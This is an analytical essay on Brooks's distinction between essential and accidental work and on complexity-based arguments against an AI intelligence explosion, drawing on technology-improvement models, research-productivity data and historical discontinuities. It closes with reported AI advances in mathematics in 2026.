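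Making the accidental work 20 times faster achieves nearly all the gain possible from accidental work alone. Of the 21 hours that remain, 20 are essential, so a second, equally good tool would save less than one more hour. Brooks expected similarly diminishing gains from Ada, a new programming language of the 1980s, because the move away from machine code had already removed the largest accidental difficulties.

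The twofold limit holds only if the essential work takes as long as before. If AI also did that half three times faster, the overall speedup would be about 5.2 times.

Brooks suggested four ways to reduce essential work. A company can buy a program instead of writing one, which spreads the work of designing it over many users. Developers can build quick prototypes, because clients do not know exactly what they want until they have tried something. Developers can also start with a bare program that runs and add functions one at a time. Finally, organizations can train great designers, whose work he thought was nearly ten times better than average and took less effort.

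This last suggestion matters for the argument about AI because, if great designers are that much better, the time essential work takes depends heavily on who does it. Brooks regarded great designers as rare, and he did not think teaching good methods could turn ordinary designers into great ones. He therefore saw the shortage of talent as a limit on progress, but it is a different kind of limit from one that lies in the software itself.

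### What he expected from AI

In 1986, Brooks did not share many people's hope that AI would bring a tenfold gain in programming. He pointed out that speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems used quite different techniques, and he had trouble seeing how speech or image recognition would help programmers. The hard thing about building software, he wrote, was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

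Expert systems, the most widely used AI of the time, applied a general reasoning program to rules taken from human experts. Brooks imagined one that would suggest where a bug might be and which tests to run. He thought the main benefit would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones, which he called "no small contribution". The main difficulty was finding experts who knew why they did things and turning their knowledge into rules.

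Brooks was more doubtful about "automatic programming", in which a computer generates a program from a statement of the problem. The software engineer David Parnas had called this a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had. Parnas argued that people usually had to specify how to solve the problem, not just the problem itself. Brooks allowed for exceptions such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts know when to use each method. But he found it "hard even to imagine" how anyone could extend this approach to ordinary software.

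AI can now do this. Language models write ordinary programs from descriptions in plain English, and they learned how without anyone interviewing experts and writing down their rules. In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the software engineer Dan Luu had already noted that neural networks worked well for both speech and images, which undermined one of Brooks's reasons for doubt. Luu also thought a much better version of GPT-2, an early language model, could make programmers significantly more productive.

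Brooks's mistake about automatic programming does not refute his main argument, because someone still has to decide what the program should do. He similarly argued that even a perfect mathematical proof of a program's correctness shows only that the program meets its specification, and that writing a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the job.

Some recent writers apply Brooks's distinction to AI. O'Reilly's *The Mythical Agent Month* calls coding agents probably the most powerful tool ever created for tackling accidental complexity, and *The Specification Paradox* (2026) adds that the essential complexity remains in the problem itself. This fairly describes AI that only writes code. But a machine can get better at solving a problem that remains complex, so we can't infer from the distinction how much essential work AI can take over.

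### His reassessment in 1995

Nine years after the essay, Brooks wrote in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* that his argument depended on a factual question, how much of the total effort was still accidental. He put the share at "about half or less", but stressed that this was only his opinion and that measurement could in principle settle the question. He noted that none of his critics had put it as high as nine-tenths.

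Brooks still saw no silver bullet. He now thought his forecast that many innovations together would bring a tenfold gain in productivity was "if anything, too optimistic". Good productivity figures were hard to find, so he relied mostly on the impressions of other experts. Tom DeMarco had not seen any organization achieve a tenfold gain. Ed Yourdon reported that people were getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools.

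Yourdon's fivefold gain is consistent with Brooks's forecast because it is less than tenfold, but it fits poorly with Brooks's estimate of how much of the work was accidental. By Amdahl's law, removing accidental work can bring a fivefold gain only if that work took up at least four-fifths of the time. Brooks had written in 1986 that conceptual work already took up most of the time. Either Yourdon's figure was too high, or the tools had also sped up essential work, or Brooks had underestimated how much accidental work was left.

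In 1995 Brooks also made a concession that blurred his distinction between essential and accidental work. He had counted data structures and algorithms as part of a program's essence in 1986, but he now wrote that much of a program's complexity came from its implementation, including its data structures and algorithms, and that developers could avoid whole layers of it by reusing existing components. If so, how much essential work a project requires depends partly on what other people have already built.

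### Harel's thought experiment

Harel agreed with most of Brooks's specific points but found the essay too bleak. He objected that it drew a sharp line between essence and accident, judged each invention in isolation, and looked only ten years ahead.

Harel attacked the distinction by imagining that Brooks had published the same essay in 1952. In Harel's account, programmers then struggled with small one-person programs that would take 100 or 200 lines in a modern language. Brooks would have told them to expect no great improvement, yet this kind of work became about ten times easier over the next 25 years.

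Brooks replied in the 1995 chapter by correcting the history. He said that by 1952 about eight programmers had developed a complex program for processing the US census, and that by 1956 General Electric was running a payroll system with more than 80,000 words of code. He also said that nobody could have written the essay in 1952, because accidental difficulties obviously took up much of the work then.

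The historical correction is fair, but the second reply assumes that programmers can recognize accidental difficulties while working with them. Luu reports that he has worked with people this century who thought assembly language, a notation very close to machine code, was basically as productive as any high-level language. Some people in 1952 could well have believed the same.

Brooks had better answers to Harel's other objections. Inventors had promoted each silver bullet as sufficient by itself and promised quick results, so it was reasonable to test each claim separately and over a short period. He also doubted that anyone could forecast beyond ten years, and asked who in 1975 had predicted the microcomputer revolution of the 1980s. He added that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". So we can't use the ten-year forecast to judge how far software productivity could rise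 in the long run.

### Can anyone know the accidental share in advance?

Luu argues that nobody can set a limit on future gains. Doing so would require counting the work that people do not attempt because current tools make it too difficult. Any survey of how programmers spend their time leaves out those tasks, which makes accidental difficulty look smaller than it is.

One of his examples is a routine job at work, in which he copied a large set of logs, the records computers keep of their activity, and sorted the entries by type. In 1986 he would have lacked modern scripting languages, and he thinks the code to manage connections and handle errors could alone have taken ten times as long to write as the whole job took him. He would also have had to write the code for reading the logs by hand, which he thinks would have taken an hour or more instead of a few minutes. Even with modern tools,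 he still considers the job almost entirely accidental. If the logs had used a more uniform format, he could have analysed them with a standard search tool instead of writing code.

Another of Luu's examples shows how better tools make new tasks possible. He sometimes queries his company's performance data, and a query can use a year of one processor's time yet finish within minutes. He estimates that in 1986 each query would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers. Only 27 were ever built, according to one source, so no programmer at an ordinary company would have considered running such a query. Luu believes essential difficulty makes up less than 1 percent of this kind of work, which by Amdahl's law would leave room for more than a hundredfold gain.

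These are one programmer's estimates for tasks he chose, and they cover more than three decades of progress from many tools. So they do not refute Brooks's forecast about a single invention in a single decade. Luu also treats Brooks's argument as a twofold limit on the gains from all new technology combined. Brooks applied that limit only to attacks on accidental difficulty, and he thought some new technology, such as prototyping tools, helped with the essential part.

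Luu's objection to the distinction between essential and accidental work is stronger. Brooks thought that buying a ready-made component could reduce essential work, but that a better programming language could reduce only accidental work. Yet the same component may come as a separate product or as part of a language, and it makes little sense to say that it removes essential difficulty in one case and accidental difficulty in the other.

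The logs raise a similar problem. Luu counts their inconsistent format as accidental because someone could have chosen a better one. Brooks would probably have called it essential, as an example of conformity, because the programmer has to accept a format that other people designed. They could agree on how Luu spent every hour and still disagree about how much of that time was accidental, so Brooks's "question of fact" is harder to settle by measurement than he supposed.

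### What survives

Brooks's arithmetic still holds, whatever we call the two parts of a job. If a tool speeds up only one part, the other limits the gain. For example, a company cannot double its output by automating coding if coding takes up only a third of its developers' time.

Brooks's figure of "about half" is much less secure, because he offered it as an opinion about the work of his own time. He did not hold the stronger view that essential work can never become much faster. At a later panel on the essay, described in InfoQ's *No Silver Bullet Summary*, Linda Northrop agreed that there was no silver bullet but said the results had been "breathtaking" when her team did focus on essential complexity.

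Brooks's point about clients also holds up well. If people have to try a program before they can say what they want, even instant programming will not produce the right program at once, because someone still has to use each version for a while to find out what is wrong with it.

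## How is complexity used to argue against a singularity?

Brooks did not apply his argument to machines that improve themselves, but other writers have since used complexity to argue against a singularity. They have meant different things by complexity: tangled code, sciences that get harder as they advance, problems that need impossible amounts of computing, and the practical difficulty of running an AI laboratory.

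### Is software hard by nature?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, came closest to Brooks's argument in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the website Edge. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because of something inherent in software. He thought no question mattered more for the future of humanity if the forecasts of Kurzweil and others were at all credible.

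Lanier's main complaint was that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". Programmers have to get everything right, and they must keep new code compatible with old code that someone else wrote for another purpose. He gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour. His new laptop was far faster, but the program now had to run overnight. Doubling the data often more than doubles the work, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

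Lanier blamed some of the trouble on programmers' habits. For example, writing code that the next programmer can easily change takes extra time, so anyone in a hurry skips it. But he thought such failings "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code".

Lanier also argued directly against self-improvement. Software and living things both build up layers, some of which change much faster than others. Web pages, for example, change faster than browsers. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network running on an old operating system would become clever enough to rewrite that system. Lanier answered that in every known example, a layer that can change fast can't change very much. Germs, for instance, quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

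This fits Ord's point that an AI can redesign its harness in seconds but gains little from doing so. But it is doubtful as a general law. Lanier's own examples included the human mind, in which learning is the fast layer and inherited biology the slow one. What people learn has changed radically in the past ten thousand years, even though their brains have hardly changed.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that complex software can be very reliable, and cited the programs that land aircraft. He also argued that software had improved. He said his teams of three or four people did in a few months what, 25 years earlier, would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, far more slowly than computing power per dollar.

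These figures barely weaken the argument from complexity. Doubling every six years brings a gain of about 3.2 times in a decade, well short of the tenfold gain that Brooks hoped many innovations together would bring. The growth is also steady, which is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil's better reply was that nobody needs to write an intelligent program line by line. With neural networks and similar methods, a programmer writes a learning procedure and the complicated behaviour develops from the data. He compared this with the human genome, which shows that a compact design can produce something far more complex than itself. He put the genome at 23 million bytes once the repetition is removed, whereas a full description of the brain's connections would take about a million times as much information.

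Language models have proved him right, but developers still need ordinary programs to prepare the data, coordinate thousands of chips and run the tests. Lanier's complaints apply to those programs.

### Does a science get harder as it advances?

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that the singularity was far too simple a story. He accused its supporters of taking one smooth curve, usually the growth of computing power, and extending it to fields where progress depends on many other things.

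One of his examples was direct links between brains and computers, through which people could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts projected that by 2020 such links would be as fast as speech. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit. To remove that obstacle, scientists would have to learn much more about how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain, and the curve of past speeds contained no information about that. Similarly, a new chip might take many more measurements from a drop of blood, but doctors already had more than they could use.

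This objection works well against Kurzweil, who forecasts from trends, but much less well against Good, whose argument does not depend on them.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves gave the argument from complexity its best-known name, the "complexity brake," in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They wrote that Kurzweil's timetable, which put the singularity at about 2045, would require a massive acceleration in brain science. They expected progress to slow instead, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example was the brain. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprinted, they wrote that the closer researchers look, the more variation they find among neurons.

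A complete map of the brain would not be enough either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlighted their comparison with birds, where an anatomical diagram does not explain how all the parts work together in flight.

The research group AI Impacts broke Allen's argument into steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Developers could get the software for human-level AI by understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought each of these unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts considered the claims about speed to be the weak point. Allen described progress as slow and the remaining distance as long but measured neither, so it is hard to conclude that researchers would miss a particular date.

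Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, partly with the genome argument he had used against Lanier. He argued that the genome is too small to specify a separate design for every circuit, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. Biologists have had the human genome for more than twenty years and still cannot work out from it how a brain thinks.

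In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued that nobody had to understand the brain first, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. He turned out to be right that such understanding wasn't needed, but wrong about scanning. Developers built today's language models by training them on huge amounts of text, without the "scientifically deep understanding of cognition" that Allen and Greaves had thought essential.

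So the complexity brake did not prevent people from building very capable AI, but it may still make AI harder to improve. Researchers who do not know why a model works have to find many improvements by trial and error, which takes time.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

Another version of the argument comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how fast the computing needed for a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 possible routes through ten cities and about 61 quadrillion through twenty, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Walsh argues that even exponential gains in machine performance are not enough for problems of this kind, and that some problems are "undecidable", which means no program can solve every case of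 them, however fast it runs.

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam applied this idea to self-improvement in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He observed that chemists could buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still could not calculate exactly how most molecules behave. Even their fastest approximations needed four times as much computing power when a system doubled in size. By analogy, he supposed that a mind twice as intelligent might be four times as hard to design.

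Suppose a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do twice as much design work in the same time, but because the difficulty of design rises with the square of intelligence, its successor is only √2 times as intelligent, a gain of about 40 percent. The next gain is 19 percent, and later ones are smaller. Together, these gains never more than double the first AI's intelligence. Naam concluded that this was "not a takeoff".

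The arithmetic is correct, but it contains an assumption that Naam doesn't mention. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, his rule for each new generation is:

$$I_{\text{new}}^2 = 4\,I_{\text{old}}$$

Under this rule, every AI has to design its successor from scratch. Real developers keep the code, data and experimental results they already have. If each AI only has to do the additional work, the rule becomes:

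$$I_{\text{new}}^2 = I_{\text{old}}^2 + 4\,I_{\text{old}}$$

| Generation after the first AI | Starting from scratch | Building on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 19.7 |

With this one change, intelligence keeps rising indefinitely, by nearly the same amount in each generation, instead of leveling off at twice its starting point. That is a very different outcome, but it still isn't an explosion, so Naam's conclusion holds on these figures.

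The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, criticized another of Naam's assumptions, that computing power stays fixed. An AI that meets diminishing returns on one set of chips can try to get more. In Naam's model, doubling the number of chips would double the ceiling. Gwern also ridiculed an earlier version of Naam's post, in which the AI's successor was only 70 percent as intelligent as the AI. The AI could have done better by copying itself. Naam's revised figures avoid this mistake.

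Gwern objected more broadly that the theorems about hard problems usually concern methods that guarantee an exact answer even in the worst case. People often don't need that guarantee. Computer scientists have solved the travelling salesman problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

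Naam had also named protein folding as a problem that was still hard after decades of work. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. It learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out, rather than calculating the motion of every atom. The exact calculation is as difficult as ever, but biologists seldom need it, and the proteins in living things aren't the worst cases that the theorems cover. AlphaFold's success undermines Naam's use of the example, though it could not have come so quickly without those decades of laboratory work.

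Gwern also argued that small gains in ability can matter a lot. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2882. The ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 percent in single games and win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Such examples show how an AI could defeat human competitors despite diminishing returns, but not that its progress would speed up.

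Walsh had already conceded that much of AI consists of finding good answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. He added that for some problems even a superhuman intelligence could not find a good approximation. That is true, but he did not show that improving AI is one of those problems. Neither did Naam, whose square law was only an analogy with chemistry.

### Friction in AI research

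In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert put the argument in terms of daily work at an AI laboratory. He agreed that AI models were becoming central to developing new models and that large social changes were coming. But he expected progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction would use up more and more of the added effort. He called this "lossy self-improvement" and cited Allen's complexity brake in support.

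Lambert's first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can work to lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. But a lower loss does not always make a model more useful, and the best researchers have to improve many things at once without damaging any of them. Lambert says more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the stages after a model's first long training run, is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better network designs and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

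The second is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Agents based on similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas. Lambert expects that the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take will ultimately limit progress.

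The third concerns money and politics. Researchers compete for computing power, and managers decide which projects get it. Lambert doubts that any company would leave billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI models without human involvement. He does not consider this friction substantial, but he expects it to remain no matter how good the models become.

A reader replied that better models would create their own training material, starting with mathematics, where useful problems are almost endless, and then moving on to programming and physics. This is reasonable where a computer can check the results, as it can for a formal proof. It is less convincing for Lambert's first friction, because no automatic test can determine whether a change has made a general-purpose model better overall.

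Lambert's second friction depends on people continuing to assign the tasks. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay in favour of a fast takeoff, questions this by imagining humans who are like current AI. They could do narrow parts of founding a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign the work. Real humans don't need that help, and the essay argues that future AI won't need it from humans. Lambert's count of tasks per researcher would then not matter, though the agents might still duplicate one another's ideas and wait for the same experiments.

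### The argument rebuilt

With the help of Brooks's distinction, these objections can form a stronger case than any of them makes alone:

1. Making better AI involves essential work, such as deciding what to try and what counts as success, and accidental work, such as writing the code for an experiment.
2. Tools that speed up only the accidental work soon stop helping much, because the essential work then takes up nearly all the time.
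3. The essential work gets harder as AI becomes more capable.
4. If AI takes over the essential work too, it will not get better at this work fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty.
5. Each further gain of the same proportion will therefore take at least as long as the one before, and no intelligence explosion will occur.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, even if Luu is right that people will disagree about which tasks are essential. With neural networks, the essential work includes choosing the data, the training goals and the tests.

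Premise 2 is Amdahl's law. How soon the gains run out depends on how much of AI research is essential, which none of these writers measures. Lambert's experience suggests that the essential share is large at the leading laboratories.

The third premise is plausible as a long-run tendency, and Lambert reports that training a leading model keeps getting more complex. But some advances simplify AI systems. Researchers used to build separate systems for translating, summarizing and answering questions, and a single language model now does all three. Such advances can make the next improvements easier to find for a while.

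Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Brooks calculated what better tools could do for a designer who stayed the same, and critics' historical examples have the same limitation. Naam pointed to Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked on designing better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Processors still took roughly the same time to double in power. But Intel's engineers, like Engelbart's team, kept the same brains while their tools improved. If the designer improves too, the essential work speeds up, and Brooks's arithmetic no longer sets a fixed limit on the total gain.

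That doesn't make premise 4 false. A designer can improve steadily and still fall behind if the problems get harder more quickly. One reason to expect this is Walsh's observation that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. AI might have the same trouble, although developers can change a model's learning algorithm directly and test the result. To defend premise 4, critics need to compare how fast the designer improves with how fast the problems get harder, and an argument that AI research is complicated establishes only that the problems are hard.

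### Hard for any mind, or only for ours?

An improving designer might be able to overcome the difficulty, depending on its source. Some problems would be hard for any mind, while others are hard for humans because our memory, attention and ability to communicate are limited. Some work is also slow because designers, however intelligent, have to test their ideas in the world. The table shows what each version of the argument depends on.

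| Version | Hard for any mind | Hard for human minds | Slow because of tests in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier: software is unwieldy by nature | Yes | No | No |
| Nordmann: one fast trend depends on slower fields | No | Partly | Yes |
| Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake | No | Yes | Partly |
| Naam and Walsh: computational complexity | Yes | No | No |
| Lambert: friction in AI research | No | Yes | Yes |

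Only difficulties that would defeat any mind could permanently rule out an intelligence explosion, and critics have the least evidence for these. Mathematicians have proved that some problems are undecidable, but nobody has proved anything similar about finding better ways to train AI. Lanier himself claimed only "some metaphorical support" for the idea that software is unwieldy by nature.

Human limits can also be used to argue for a sudden change. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake works largely because each scientist can master only so much specialized knowledge and has to rely on colleagues for the rest. An AI that could absorb a whole field and share everything it learned with thousands of copies would not face that problem in the same form. If human limits are what holds AI research back now, that is a reason to expect slow progress until AI takes over the research, and perhaps a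 jump afterward.

Real-world tests would delay even a very intelligent designer. Replying to Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, William Hertling (2014) imagined an AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training, one hour of assessment and one hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. Running the tests one after another would take 1.4 years, and Hertling thought the AI would be too large to run many of them at once.

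The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If the AI could run 100 tests at a time, the whole round would take five days. It could also try its ideas on small models first, or choose them so well that it needed far fewer than 1,000 tests. But better judgment can't reduce the time to zero, because even the best idea has to go through training before anyone knows that it works. These delays are much shorter for software than for medicine, where a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or get worse.

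The need for tests sets a minimum time for each round of improvement, which is a good reason to doubt a takeoff that lasts minutes or hours. But it doesn't make the gains shrink from one round to the next, so it can't rule out a large change over a few years. Hertling rejected the idea that an AI would far surpass humans within minutes, days or weeks. He still expected cheaper computing to let the AI that had needed 10,000 computers run on one after twenty years. By then, he thought, there would be a civilization of such AIs running faster than human minds, and he was willing to call that a singularity.

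## Do complex fields resist sudden gains in practice?

If complexity holds back progress, complicated technologies should improve more slowly than simple ones, and sudden jumps in them should be rare. Engineers and economists have checked parts of this prediction against data from many industries. In 2026, AI progressed very quickly in some of the most complicated fields.

### Why linked parts are harder to improve

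McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of how a technology gets cheaper. They treat the technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. A change to one part also changes the cost of every part that depends on it, as when a heavier engine forces a car maker to redesign the brakes. Inventors work by trial and error:

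1. They pick a part at random.
2. They identify the group of parts that it affects, including the part itself. The number of parts in this group is *d*.
3. They draw a new cost at random for every part in the group.
4. They keep the new versions if the group's total cost has fallen. Otherwise they go back to the old ones.

Progress slows as the design improves, because fewer random changes are better than what the inventors already have. Suppose every part now costs 0.1, and a new version of a part is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If the parts are independent, a new version of one has a 10 percent chance of being cheaper. If two parts have to change together, the chance that their total cost falls is only 2 percent, and with three parts it is less than half a percent.

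After a large number of attempts, *t*, the cost follows a power law:

$$\text{cost} \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. It equals 1 in both the example above and the table.

| Parts that change together (*d*) | Cost after attempts double | Increase in attempts needed to cut cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of previous cost | 10 times |
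| 2 | 71% | 100 times |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 87% | 100,000 times |

The formula does not include the total number of parts. If each part affects the same number of others, a machine with a thousand parts eventually gains as much from each doubling of attempts as a machine with ten, though it takes longer to reach that stage. Brooks argued that complexity grows faster than size because parts interact. In this model, size does little lasting harm to these gains unless it also increases the number of parts that have to change together.

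In real designs, some parts have many more links than others, and the heavily linked parts can become bottlenecks. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, one such part sometimes came to account for most of the remaining cost. The total cost then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever a random attempt improved that part. So complexity can make progress slower on average but also more sudden.

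### How modules help

Designers can weaken the effect by reducing the number of links. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) traces the idea of such interactions to Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI. Simon argued that complex systems often consist of nearly independent modules, whose parts interact strongly with one another but weakly with the rest of the system. If better modules reduced *d* from five to two, cutting costs tenfold would take 100 times as many attempts instead of 100,000 times as many.

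Physics limits how far engineers can isolate the parts of a design from one another. Basnet and Magee summarize work by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with complex machines such as those that combine mechanical and electrical parts. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep the components from affecting one another. Machines that handle a lot of power need closely matched parts to transfer it efficiently, and they produce heat and other side effects that disturb neighbouring parts. Limits on weight and space also lead designers to make one part do several jobs.

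Software is more like a chip in this respect, because physics hardly prevents programmers from dividing a program into separate modules. The links that Brooks and Lanier complained about come mostly from outside rules, old code and hurried work, and some of them would disappear if programmers had more time.

### Does the model fit the facts?

McNerney and colleagues plotted costs for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors, and the curves roughly followed power laws. In earlier studies, each doubling of cumulative production typically reduced the cost to 80 percent of its previous level. The model gives this figure when γ times *d* is about 3. But the fit supports only the shape of the curve, because they had not measured the links in these technologies and noted that γ is hard to measure separately. A technology might improve slowly because its parts are linked (a high *d*) or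 because each part is hard to improve (a high γ).

Basnet and Magee tested whether more complex technologies improve more slowly, using 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3 and 65 percent a year. Nobody had mapped how the parts of most of these technologies depend on one another, so Basnet and Magee searched patents for signs of conflict between parts. They read 60 patents closely to find words that often signal such conflicts ("prevent" was one candidate), then counted the six most useful words in each technology's patents. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the speed of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and the probability of chance alone producing a correlation this strong was about 0.002.

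A correlation of 0.56 accounts for a little under a third of the variation in speed, so most of it has other causes. The word count is also a crude measure, because patent lawyers in some fields may write more about problems. Still, the result is real evidence for the argument from complexity, and much better evidence than a handful of chosen examples.

The model's weakest assumption is that inventors try changes blindly. McNerney and colleagues acknowledged that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and experience. Training neural networks is an extreme case of such informed design. A large network contains billions of numbers that all affect one another, and random changes would almost never improve it. Developers use calculus to work out which way to adjust each number and then adjust them all at once. Choosing the training method and the data is closer to trial and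 error, so the model may describe that part of AI research better.

In the model, improvement also depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of years. With *d* equal to three, a tenfold improvement is slow if each attempt takes a month, but could come quickly if a machine made a thousand attempts overnight.

### Eighteen times the effort

Chips have a more modular design than most technologies, yet they became much harder to improve. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth as the product of two terms:

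$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of effective researchers}$$

Research productivity is the percentage growth that a given amount of research brings. Bloom and colleagues are Thorstad's source for the finding that each doubling of chip density took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Density had kept growing at about the same rate, so research productivity had fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Chip makers had to double their research effort about every ten years to maintain the pace. Bloom and colleagues found declining research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

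These figures support Thorstad's view that good ideas get harder to find, but the difficulty rose slowly compared with the gains. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over this period, while annual research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density, so a technology can become harder to improve and still give large returns to extra research.

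The decline also depends on what counts as equal progress. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. The last doubling before 2014 added about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one after 1971. If progress is measured by transistors added, each researcher had become far more productive. But percentage growth is the right measure for an intelligence explosion, because the claim is that the growth rate itself will rise.

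The chip industry increased its research effort by about 7 percent a year for more than four decades. Its history is therefore much better evidence about the effects of gradual increases than about what would happen if AI increased research effort a hundredfold in a short time.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years' worth of progress at the old rate and reached 800 95 years early.

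AI Impacts called a jump large if it amounted to at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events met both conditions:

| Event | What jumped | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
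| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

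Such jumps happened in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. The chance of one in any given year of a trend was about 1 in 1,000, and jumps supplied on average 14 percent of all the progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those proved large and robust on closer study, a possibility the survey considers, the share would fall to 8 percent.

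The jumps were mostly in features that people could improve at the expense of other things. Large jumps (robust or not) occurred in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends in overall product performance. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air, but its shells were small and its barrel needed frequent replacement. The first Atlantic cable beat ships for short messages but was so slow that a ship would have been faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words.

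This pattern fits the argument from complexity, since overall performance usually depends on many parts working well together. But six trends are a small sample, and the study did not measure complexity. Grace asked whether trends are smoother when they depend on more parts, and noted that the eight trends in basic physics, where one might expect the most jumps, were not especially jumpy.

Steady progress can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Anyone tracking both range and speed could have predicted the jump.

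Some jumps also marked the start of faster growth. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the first ceramic superconductors, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees Celsius a year, up from 0.41. So a jump is some evidence that further rapid progress will follow, although Grace warned that this was a quick observation.

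### Where AI moved fast in 2026

Mathematics had the most striking gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems, and AI also solved famous open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI, and OpenAI solved what Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, regards as the two big open problems in optimization.

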